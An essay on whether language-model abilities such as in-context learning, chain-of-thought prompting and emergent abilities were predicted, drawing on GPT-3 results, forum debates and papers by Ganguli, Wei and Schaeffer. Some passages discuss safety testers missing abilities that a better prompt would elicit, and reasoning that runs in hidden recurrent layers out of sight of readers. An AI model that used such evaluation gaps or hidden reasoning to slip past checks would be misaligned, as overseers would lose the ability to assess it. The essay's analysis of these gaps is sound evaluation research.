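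There were also good reasons to expect disappointment. GPT-2's scores were far below those of fine-tuned models. Loss could keep falling while the model remained very poor at following examples. Recent increases in model size had also brought little improvement on at least one hard test, LAMBADA, in which a model must understand a whole passage to predict its last word. Roughly doubling the size of the best model, from 8 to 17 billion parameters, had raised the score by 1.5 points.

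Shortly before GPT-3, some critics had looked at evidence and argued in print against further scaling. Brown and colleagues quote their conclusion, drawn from a small gain on the LAMBADA benchmark, that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the LAMBADA record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them.

Gwern says he made a similar misjudgement. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he writes that he had thought, "the scaling papers notwithstanding", that results from several models of up to 17 billion parameters showed the curves starting to bend. He had read the forecasts but gave more weight to other evidence, which can be a reasonable mistake.

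### What GPT-3 added

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

| Parameters | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, 64 examples | LAMBADA, no examples | LAMBADA, 15 examples |
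|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 42.7 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

On LAMBADA, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the large models, a change with scale that nobody seems to have predicted. On TriviaQA, however, examples raised the score of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was slightly smaller than GPT-2, by more than 12 points. In-context learning was therefore already useful at GPT-2's size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it arose only at 175 billion parameters.

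How far could someone have predicted the largest model's scores from small ones? On TriviaQA with examples, the four smallest models, of 125, 350, 760 and 1,300 million parameters, scored 7.0, 16.3, 26.5 and 32.1. A least-squares line through those points, with size on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\text{score} \approx 20.5 + 25.1\,(\log_{10} N - 2.66),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in millions. It gives 57 per cent at 13 billion parameters, and the model scored 57.5. At 175 billion it gives 85 per cent, well above the real 71.2, so it overstates the gain. On Natural Questions, the same method gives 27 per cent for the largest model, which in fact scored 29.9.

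By the end of 2019, OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, close to the sizes used here. An outsider could have run a similar test on them. The scores would probably have been lower, because GPT-2 had trained on less text. The tasks in the calculation above were also chosen with hindsight, and someone in 2019 would not have known for which tasks the lines would stay straight.

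Arithmetic shows the danger of extrapolating from small models. Ganguli and colleagues used the example of three-digit addition, where a line fitted to the smallest models' scores would have stayed near zero. Brown and colleagues tested ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and scores generally jumped between the two largest models. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and everything else less than 10 per cent of the time. With examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition, about 25 per cent on four-digit addition and 29 per cent on two-digit multiplication.

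GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

But the surprise here came mostly from the model's size and less from the examples. The largest model did much better at arithmetic with no examples than any smaller model did with them. Bommasani and colleagues note that GPT-3's addition also improved dramatically once users put commas in the numbers, so the published scores understate what it could do.

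Brown and colleagues ran a cleaner test of learning from the prompt, in which they inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original. The largest model succeeded 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. It probably had not seen this task in training, so the examples seem to have taught it something. Performance on such word puzzles generally improved smoothly with model size, although none of the models could reverse a word's letters. Progress in the clearest case of in-context learning was therefore fairly gradual, and the sudden jump was in a skill that the model could partly use without examples.

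GPT-3 mainly made in-context learning work better. On TriviaQA it beat fine-tuned models that also answered from memory, the best of which scored 60.5 per cent. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above an older fine-tuned model at 69.0 and far below the best one at 89.0. On WiC, a SuperGLUE test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing.

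### How readers took it

According to Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the announcement of GPT-3 drew "remarkably little interest from researchers", and much of the public comment was dismissive. The essay calls GPT-3's meta-learning "unpredicted", but also says that the benefits of scale continued "as forecasted by OpenAI". These statements are consistent if the forecast was about loss and general improvement. Given the GPT-2 paper, however, "unpredicted" is too strong a word for the ability itself.

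Within days, a machine-learning practitioner who had built a chatbot on GPT-2 took the opposite view in an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who write about AI risk, calling the GPT-3 paper disappointing. He argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, and that everyone already knew bigger models did better. He also doubted that the arithmetic results showed learning from examples, because a model that can already add should not need 50 sums to identify the task as addition. He thought it would be remarkable if the model were working out an unfamiliar formal system from the prompt, but that the paper had not tested for this.

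One commenter asked the reviewer what he would have predicted about a 175-billion-parameter model, and suggested that without clear predictions his review was hindsight bias. He answered that he would have expected lower loss and better results with and without fine-tuning, with fine-tuned models still ahead. All of that was broadly right. The commenter objected that this only meant existing trends would continue to some unknown degree, and that nobody could have predicted the curves for particular tests.

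Both had a point. The critic's forecast follows from what was in print by early 2020, but he wrote it down only after seeing the results, and it would also have fitted a much weaker GPT-3. He was an experienced user of GPT-2, and he was surprised by how *large* a model had to be before it could do arithmetic from examples, which he had expected sooner. Another experienced user, who had tried several ways to make GPT-2 do sums and always failed, had expected it later. After GPT-3 succeeded, he more than doubled his estimate of how likely current techniques were to lead to superintelligence.

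A third reader thought that the GPT-2 paper had made a prediction and that GPT-3 had confirmed it. He had known of the prediction but, "deep down", had expected some catch. He said his confidence that language models would go on improving with scale had risen from 60 to 90 per cent. He gave those figures from memory, so they deserve the same caution as the recollections in Fischhoff and Beyth's study. Even so, calling the result "anticipated" leaves out his surprise when a forecast he had found plausible came true.

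### The exchange of 2021

The question came up again on LessWrong in 2021, in an argument about whether AI progress is continuous. One participant held that competent observers in 2018 could have predicted GPT-3's measured performance by extending lines on charts, in the spirit of the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects fairly gradual progress. Gwern asked him to name anyone who in 2018 had forecast GPT-2's behaviour at about 1.5 billion parameters and few-shot learning after another tenfold increase. The participant named no one and replied that this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's scores.

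Another participant built an argument on that silence:

1. Anyone who could predict a model's abilities from its size would have something of immense value, both for safety and for profit.
2. People who understand that value would make such predictions unless doing so was too hard or too expensive.
3. Nobody made them.
4. Therefore it was too hard or too expensive, and the method of extending trends does not yield the predictions that matter.

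The defender of trends drew a different conclusion from the same silence:

1. A failure to predict something counts against a theory only if people who held the theory made predictions about it.
2. Nobody had found a follower of Christiano who called GPT-3's abilities impossible or very unlikely, and the other side conceded this.
3. The trends that the theory told people to extend had in fact continued.
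4. Therefore the silence does no damage to the theory, and the continued trends support it.

The first argument is weakest at its second premise. A company that could predict abilities from size would have good reason to train the model and say nothing. The participant who made the argument partly conceded this, noting that OpenAI could be said to have made a prediction by betting heavily on scale. Outsiders had less to gain, since few people earned money or reputation from published forecasts of this kind. Many may never have asked the question. "Too expensive" also does not mean "unpredictable", because a forecast that takes a month of experiments is still possible.

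The third premise is also shaky, because it rests on one person's failure to name a forecast in an online discussion, not on a search of the literature. Gwern had also asked for a text from 2018, which narrowly excluded the GPT-2 paper, published in February 2019. Even without that limit, the paper would not have met his demand for a stated size. A forecast that did state a size might have been right about some tasks and wrong about others. Ten times GPT-2's size is 15 billion parameters, and the nearest model in the GPT-3 series, at 13 billion, learned well from examples on TriviaQA but failed at nearly all the arithmetic.

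If, as the defender argues, supporters of his theory never said what abilities to expect, GPT-3 could not prove them wrong, but they can't claim its abilities as a success either. They can take credit for the trend in loss. The defender admitted that people in general make very few specific predictions about such things, and said he was writing forecasting questions to try to change this. That seems the best explanation for the lack of predictions before GPT-3, which is mainly evidence of how few people were forecasting and only weak evidence of how hard forecasting was.

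Another objection was that the smooth trend was in the wrong variable. The participants were discussing perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per word, so lower is better. GPT-2 had scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5, but these scores don't matter for their own sake. One participant pointed out that revenue from such models would stay at zero for years and then rise, and that no one could use perplexity to predict when revenue would rise without knowing how low perplexity had to be before customers would pay. He contrasted this with Go, where one can draw a horizontal line at the level of human professionals on a chart of programs' ratings and see roughly when the programs will start to win.

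The defender replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so the jump means little. He also found it suspicious that the things that jumped were hard to measure, while the things that moved smoothly were easy to measure. Another participant pointed out that arithmetic is easy to measure and had jumped. That participant suggested that an ability may improve along a smooth S-shaped curve as models grow, but developers build models at widely spaced sizes. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters could then take a model from the bottom of the curve to a point much higher on it.

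The wrong-variable objection is sound for arithmetic, because in 2020 nobody had published a threshold for turning a perplexity score into a forecast of three-digit addition. It is much weaker for in-context learning in general, because the GPT-2 paper had already plotted a better variable, scores on actual tasks, against model size.

### Verdict in the four senses

Radford and colleagues published the idea of in-context learning in February 2019 and tried it on GPT-2, so it is false that in-context learning as a named ability was unpredicted. More specific results, such as GPT-3's exact score on three-digit addition, do appear to have been unpredicted.

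The record does not show that in-context learning was considered improbable. Some critics thought further scaling was a poor route, and Gwern says he expected its returns to shrink. Those doubts were about scaling in general, and no one is known to have published a probability for strong few-shot learning before GPT-3. Later reports of surprise can't substitute for such a forecast.

Whether the result was predictable depends on the task. For question answering, a researcher in 2019 could have tested small models with examples in the prompt and extrapolated to larger ones, with errors of perhaps 10 or 15 points at the largest size. For arithmetic, that method would have predicted almost no ability, and there is no sign that anyone had a better method at the time.

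In-context learning was foreseeable, since competent people gave a sound reason to expect it from public evidence. It is much more reasonable to call the sudden arrival of arithmetic between 13 and 175 billion parameters unforeseeable, although someone might reasonably have expected models to learn to add eventually. It would also be wrong to say that all of this was obvious. In early 2020, the best public demonstration of in-context learning was a model that scored 4 per cent on Natural Questions, and a sensible reader could have seen that score and decided to keep fine-tuning.

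## Chain-of-thought gains: a discovery that few had read

When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication, it got 29 per cent of the answers right. In July 2020, less than two months after they published that figure, people playing a text adventure game found that GPT-3 did better if a character in the story worked through the problem aloud. The technique, later called chain-of-thought prompting, became well known only in 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues measured its effect on standard tests.

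The players had discovered an ability without forecasting it, so this doesn't show that anyone had reason to expect it. But once someone publishes a discovery, others can't rightly say that nobody knew. An unread discovery is a dated, accessible report of an ability that those who later reported surprise had not read or had ignored.

### Why written steps help

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. The text passes through the network's layers once, the network gives probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats after a token is chosen and added to the text. The network therefore does no more computation for the first digit of 47 × 86 than for the word "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

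Most people can't multiply 47 by 86 in one go. They work out 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 4,042. A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this in the passes that produce the answer. If it writes down the two products first, it can read them back as part of the text, and each pass has less to compute. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) compares this to giving a person scratch paper. It adds that the steps must come before the answer, because a model that has already given an answer will only rationalise it.

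Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple formula for the gain. If a problem has $n$ steps and the network gets each one right with probability $P$, it gets the whole problem right with probability $P^n$. Writing the steps out makes each one easier, which raises $P$, and a small rise in $P$ has a large effect. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent, for example, raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 59 to 95 per cent. The formula also suggests why small networks gain little. A network that got each step right only 50 per cent of the time would solve just 3 per cent of five-step problems, even with its working written out. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one.

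Writing out steps helps a lot, but GPT-3 did not do it unprompted. Gwern speculates that this is because people rarely show their working in the text that such models learn to imitate, so the model gives an answer straight away, which is often a bad guess. An ability can then stay hidden until someone finds a prompt that brings it out. Finding that prompt is a form of elicitation, which also includes giving the model tools or further training.

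### Players and their transcripts

The idea of training a network to explain its answers is older than GPT-3. In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues published about 100,000 algebra problems with written rationales and trained a network to write a rationale before giving its answer. Any specialist could have read the paper. But its network was trained on rationales, and the paper did not predict that a general language model would write useful ones on request.

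According to Gwern, users noticed that GPT-3 failed at multiplication but could often manage it if they staged a dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step. Some used OpenAI's own service, and many were playing AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. The game was one of the few ways for the public to use GPT-3. A commenter in MetaFilter's *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020) gave its price as $10 a month after a free week.

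Some of these conversations survive. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Gwern's website links to several from 4chan, an anonymous message board, including one in which players talk to Holo, a wolf goddess from a series of Japanese novels. It also lists two tweets by KaryoKleptid from 17 July 2020. In one, KaryoKleptid reports that teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another "also seems to work".

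That summer, Zachary Robertson's LessWrong post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020) described how he had got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He used one conversation to split off the first number in the list and another to add it to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the running total went from 9 to 12 to 16 to the correct answer, 21. Twice along the way the model gave no answer, and Robertson asked for a new one. In earlier attempts it had given 5 as the sum of 0 and 4, and it never reliably learned to carry a digit.

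Robertson called the idea unoriginal and thought that any patient person with a spare hour could reproduce his results, but several readers could not. One had the GPT-3 setting switched on, pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a poor reply. The commenter on MetaFilter said that the game always used the older GPT-2 for its first response, so that reader may have been judging the wrong model. Another reader warned that the most impressive examples would be those where the human's share of the work was hardest to see. Someone replied that they expected that "over time, humans will have to do less of the work". This forecast gave no date or score, but it turned out to be right.

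At least one person went beyond transcripts in 2020, the year of GPT-3's release, and tested a prompting method on a public benchmark. Matt Brockman had one simulated speaker clarify things for another, and the title of his post that year reports 69 per cent on the development set of WiC. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on WiC, and Brown and colleagues had found that GPT-3 did no better. The result may overstate how well Brockman's prompt works, because researchers use a development set to improve a method before the final test.

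### The papers of 2021

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell credited both Robertson and KaryoKleptid, and noted that users had mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media. In the earlier demonstrations, a person had guided GPT-3 through the problem. Reynolds and McDonell proposed that many tasks didn't require this guidance, because the model could already break problems down and a general instruction could be enough, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

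They did not measure how well it worked, and the model got their own mathematical example wrong. They defined $f(x) = x \times x$ and asked for $f(f(3))$. The model worked out that $f(3) = 9$, but then answered 27 instead of 81. They wrote that someone would have to test such prompts on a range of tasks and models.

Later in 2021, the blogger Andrew Cantino published *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*. He put a line of reasoning between the question and answer in each worked example, the format that Wei, Wang and colleagues made famous. In the first of his two cases, GPT-3 had to decide whether legal compliance software was a good product to sell to startups. Without reasoning, it gave "yes" a probability of 53 per cent and "no" 42 per cent. With reasoning, "no" rose to 88 per cent. Cantino thought "no" was the right answer, but that is a matter of opinion. The second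 case, on whether some dogs are smaller than cats, had a clear answer but only two options, so a guess would be right half the time.

Cantino called the gain dramatic but "somewhat unsurprising", since teachers tell students to show their work. The comparison makes the trick seem obvious once we know it works. But it would have seemed just as apt if GPT-3 had filled its extra lines with nonsense, as a student who doesn't understand the subject might.

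Two larger projects followed that autumn. At OpenAI, Karl Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems with worked solutions. They trained one model to write solutions and another to judge which were right. According to OpenAI's summary, the system scored 55 per cent on a sample of the problems, compared with 60 per cent for children aged 9 to 12, and was nearly twice as accurate as a GPT-3 model that had only been fine-tuned. Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" while doing long additions or working out what a computer program would do. By the end of 2021, specialists had good evidence that written steps helped models trained on them.

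### What the 2022 papers measured

Wei, Wang and colleagues showed that large models could gain as much without such training, from a prompt containing eight examples with the reasoning written out. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9 per cent of GSM8K problems with ordinary examples and 58.1 per cent when the examples included reasoning. This slightly exceeded the 55 per cent that OpenAI's system had reached with thousands of training problems and a second model. The first version of the paper, from January 2022, used other models because Google did not present PaLM until April.

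In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" to each question. A later version of GPT-3 improved from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. They also tried the instruction that Reynolds and McDonell had published in February 2021, and it did nearly as well on MultiArith as the sentence that became famous, scoring 72.2 per cent.

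| Date | Who | Evidence that steps help | Who could have read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ling and colleagues | A network trained on about 100,000 problems | Readers of academic papers |
| July 2020 | 4chan players and KaryoKleptid | Single conversations | Anyone who came across the threads or tweets |
| Summer 2020 | Robertson | One complete run on a list of four numbers | Readers of LessWrong |
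| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | A few illustrations, no scores | Anyone, in a free academic paper |
| 2021 | Cantino | Two questions | Readers of his blog |
| Autumn 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues; Nye and colleagues | Scores for models trained to write steps | Readers of academic papers |
| January 2022 | Wei, Wang and colleagues | Several benchmarks, including 1,319 GSM8K test problems | Readers of academic papers |
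| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | Several benchmarks, including 600 MultiArith problems | Readers of academic papers |

### Why transcripts were not enough

On the same day as KaryoKleptid's tweets, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If a model multiplies two large numbers correctly, it can probably multiply, since the answer is hard to guess. If it fails, a better prompt might still succeed. But neither result shows how often the model would be right.

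Choosing which attempts to report makes this worse. Suppose GPT-3 solved a certain kind of problem one time in five. A player who asked for a fresh answer up to ten times would see at least one success with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. One reader of Robertson's post recommended building a prompt in much the same way, by asking again until the model gave a good answer and then keeping that answer as an example. This is a sensible way to get useful work from a model, but it can't measure how reliably the model succeeds. Robertson was more careful and said when he had asked again, but his replies to the model's mistakes also gave it information that no benchmark would provide.

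Chance matters much less with the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The standard error of a 58.1 per cent score is $\sqrt{0.581 \times 0.419 / 1319}$, or about 1.4 percentage points, so luck in the choice of problems can't explain a rise of 40 points. No collection of transcripts from 2020 could have supported such a figure, and no one could have measured it then because PaLM did not exist.

The transcripts also did not show where the technique would fail. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, published by an MIT research group, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tested a later version of GPT-3 on 100 pairs of numbers for each length, using prompts with three worked examples. For ordinary addition, spelling out the method digit by digit did not help, even on numbers of up to seven digits. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" without examples did not work either. Bengio and colleagues also used addition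 to illustrate a sudden improvement from step-by-step prompts.

Akyürek and Akyürek suggest this is because GPT-3 had probably learned a different method of addition from the one in the prompt, since its tokens often contain several digits and it does not read numbers digit by digit. When they put commas between the digits, which made the task unfamiliar, ordinary examples failed completely. Examples with steps helped a great deal, though the model still did worse than on normal numbers without any steps. Accuracy fell when they left out the digits to carry or did not mark which number was the carry.

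With 100 pairs per length, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points, so small differences in these results mean little. The study doesn't contradict Wei, Wang and colleagues, who found large gains on word problems, where a model has to work out which sums to do. But it shows that "written steps help" was too broad a conclusion, even in 2022. Anyone who had drawn that conclusion from the successes of 2020 would have been wrong about plain addition, despite being right about school maths problems.

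### Two readings of the delay

Gwern writes that the technique "was not predicted but discovered empirically after model release". His testimony deserves some weight because he publicised the technique early and could have gained by claiming to have expected it. He also complains that academic groups kept "rediscovering" it. That complaint serves his own claim to priority, but the dates support it.

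In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper. By his account, the world therefore learned a year and a half late that a public model was much more capable than anyone had thought. He sees a safety concern in this delay, which suggests to him that developers may be unable to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before they release it.

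Players reported the ability within about seven weeks of the GPT-3 paper. Most of the 19-month delay was the time academic researchers then took to measure it. The large gains of 2022 also came from PaLM and from later versions of GPT-3, so they don't measure how much the tests of May 2020 underestimated the original model.

Yet the early discovery in some ways strengthens Matuschak's case. Hobbyists found the ability within weeks, many of them while playing a game. If it had taken 19 months of expert work to find, OpenAI could hardly have been expected to find it before release. The arithmetic scores that Brown and colleagues reported came from prompts that asked for the answer at once, so they gave only a lower limit on what GPT-3 could do. Trying a few prompts with written steps would have taken very little effort. This miss therefore shows that the published tests were too narrow, not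 that testing before release is impossible.

The general problem remains, because nobody can try every prompt. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, an undated set of notes for users, recommends giving up on a task, at least for now, after several different prompts fail. That is good advice for someone with a job to finish, but a safety tester who follows it may certify that a model lacks an ability that the next prompt would have brought out.

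Even the layout of a question can hide an ability. Reynolds and McDonell tested a GPT-3 model, which they took to be the 13-billion-parameter one, on translation from French. With OpenAI's original prompt and no examples, it scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. With a simpler layout, which gave only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, it scored 33.3, higher than the 27.9 it got with ten examples in OpenAI's format. They also suspected that GPT-3 did badly on MMLU partly because it had to choose an answer with its first token. When a test underestimates a model in this way, people are surprised later when someone asks the question differently and the model appears more capable, although its weights have not changed.

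### Unpredicted, unread and new

Before July 2020, nobody is known to have predicted that a general language model would solve harder problems if a prompt made it write out the steps. Whether anyone could have foreseen this is harder to judge. It was public knowledge that these models do a fixed amount of computation per token, and Ling and colleagues had shown that a network could learn to write rationales. Together, these facts gave a competent person reason to try the idea on a large model, but not to expect it to work. Tests on GPT-2 would have been discouraging, since Gwern describes GPT-2 and earlier models as lacking the ability. However, anyone with access to GPT-3 could test the idea in an afternoon.

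By January 2022, the basic effect had been on public record for 18 months. Anonymous threads may be a weak source, but the paper by Reynolds and McDonell was ordinary academic literature, with an explanation and usable prompts. A researcher who was surprised to learn from Wei, Wang and colleagues that writing out steps could help GPT-3 had missed the earlier work. Kojima and colleagues had evidently read Reynolds and McDonell, so not everyone missed it.

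Nobody before 2022 had shown how large the gain was on standard tests, how it depended on the size of the model, or that a prompt could match a system trained for the purpose. Even a reader who knew every transcript from 2020 could still reasonably have been astonished by a rise from 17.9 to 58.1 per cent. It was therefore fair to say in 2022 that such a large effect was unexpected, but not that nobody knew models could do this.

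### From a prompt to a way of training

Developers soon began training models to write out the steps without being asked. According to Gwern, by 2023 it was standard to train models on step-by-step reasoning that other models had written. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, produced a long chain of thought before each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in early 2025 with R1, which it trained using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

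The wider public was later surprised in the same way. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) describes people who watched o1 work on a maths problem and concluded that the model had learned to reason almost overnight, but the essay traces the technique back four years. Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, makes a stronger claim in his summary of his April 2026 article, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*: the industry is "just copying a trick" that gamers invented in 2020.

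Reisner is right that the players came before the academic papers on prompting. But "just copying" leaves out the training that separates o1 from GPT-3 with a clever prompt, and Ling and colleagues had trained a network to write rationales three years before the players began. His summary corrects an account that exaggerates how sudden the invention was, but it exaggerates this too. Whether "reasoning" is the right word for what these models do is also disputed, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the science is far from settled.

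Written steps may not remain the only way past the limit of a single pass. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps. The term generally means that a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so part of the work never appears as text. Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a paper on a recurrent-depth language model in 2025, with the term in its title.

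## Emergent abilities, and how the meaning of "anticipated" changed

The players who found chain-of-thought prompting got more out of an existing model. Most claims that an ability could not have been foreseen are instead about developers training a larger model and finding that it can do something smaller ones could not. Two 2022 papers supplied the terms for describing this, and the evidence in both supports only a fairly narrow sense of "unpredictable".

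### What Ganguli and colleagues claimed

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that developers can predict a large model's loss before training it, but not its specific capabilities, the inputs people will give it, or the outputs it will produce.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of sudden jumps in capability. The first is GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second is the performance of Gopher, a series of DeepMind models, on the four-choice questions of MMLU. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, little better than guessing, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. The third is a series of Google models that write computer programs. When model size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 per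 cent, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. This is the weakest example, since the larger model still failed 87 per cent of the time.

People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they think nobody should give to a language model. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, an algorithm built for the purpose. When the prompt gave the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Accuracy simply increased with model size. The ability was unexpected because nobody had thought to test for it,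 as with chain of thought.

Outputs can be hard to predict even when the input is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, Anthropic's assistant instead listed offences by other AI systems and got some details wrong.

The paper's introduction says, without qualification, that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". The section with the evidence says only that performance on a task can *sometimes* emerge quite unpredictably. Three jumps are enough to support this weaker claim but far too few to support the one in the introduction, and the paper also contains a counterexample. The toxicity of the models' text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly with their size, so a researcher with the small models could probably have predicted it for the large ones.

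### Unpredictable by one method

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities for which performance stays near chance in models up to a certain size, then rises well above it in larger models.

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent only if the small models' scores were flat, so by definition nobody could predict these abilities "simply by extrapolating" from smaller models. They discovered that many tasks behave this way. They also measured the small models' loss on some of these tasks, but they could not tell from it where the jumps would come. Their paper leaves open whether a different method, such as fine-tuning the small models first, would have revealed more.

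The threshold also depends on how developers built the models. Wei and colleagues list an emergent gain in eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, about a third of the size of the smallest GPT-2, in models that had learned to write out intermediate steps. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, while Google's PaLM did better with only 62 billion. Better training data may explain this. Researchers first found that training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, then got a similar result at 11 billion with a different design. OpenAI added human feedback to the training and got a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to much larger ones. A forecast based only on size would have missed these effects, even if the scaling curves were smooth.

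Wei and colleagues also used "unpredictable" in a second sense. They wrote that abilities that appear with few-shot prompts are unpredictable because developers do not explicitly include the tasks in training, and because nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do. This second sense concerns what developers aimed for and what testers have tried. Developers can still expect an ability they did not aim to produce, as Radford and colleagues did when they speculated in 2019 that a large enough language model would pick up tasks from text.

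The paper also compares emergence to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and describes this as a change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. Examining a system includes far more than extrapolating from its scores, so a reader who remembers this description but forgets the definition will take away a much stronger claim than the charts support.

### Marking only complete answers

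If the problem is extrapolating from scores, then how researchers calculate those scores matters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps come from strict marking. Suppose an answer has $n$ symbols, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and errors are independent. The probability of a perfect answer is then $p^n$, the same formula Gwern applied to steps of reasoning.

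Suppose the loss on each symbol of a five-symbol answer halves whenever the model grows tenfold. The figures below are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's. If the loss per symbol is $L$, the model gets each symbol right with probability $p = e^{-L}$ and all five right with probability $e^{-5L}$.

| Parameters | Loss per symbol | Chance that a given symbol is right | Average number of wrong symbols | Chance that all five are right |
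|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 13.5% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 36.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

When only perfect answers count, the two smallest models score almost nothing and scores then rise steeply, but counting wrong symbols shows steady progress from the start.

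A short test makes the effect worse. On a test of 1,000 questions, the smallest model in the table has about a 72 per cent chance of getting none right, which would make it appear to have no ability. With a million questions, a researcher would expect about 335 correct answers and could see that the model had a slight ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked these ideas on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would need changing, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. But they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and four points are too few to show much about whether improvement is smooth or sudden.

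They then looked at BIG-Bench, where more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand appeared when answers were scored by exact match or by whether the model chose the right multiple-choice option. This would be stronger evidence if we also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two measures. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose answers were available. The models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

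The argument can be applied to GPT-3's three-digit sums, which were right 8 per cent of the time at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If the chance of a perfect answer is $e^{-nL}$, the ratio of the two losses per symbol is

$$\frac{\ln 0.80}{\ln 0.08} \approx 0.09,$$

whatever the length of the answer. The loss on the digits must therefore have fallen by about 91 per cent. Over the same increase in size, Kaplan's scaling law gives a fall of only 18 per cent in the loss on ordinary text. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, so these figures are rough, but the difference is too big to ignore. Strict marking can make steady progress on digits look sudden. It doesn't explain why models improved so much faster on digits than on text, and no one could have worked that out from the published law.

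### What the argument leaves standing

Jason Wei, the first author of the emergence paper, replied on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps become smooth under another measure, but thought that strict measures are often the ones that matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is little evidence of whether the model can add. Strict measures also matter for many dangerous abilities. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, so knowing that last year's model got most of the characters right is of little help to a defender.

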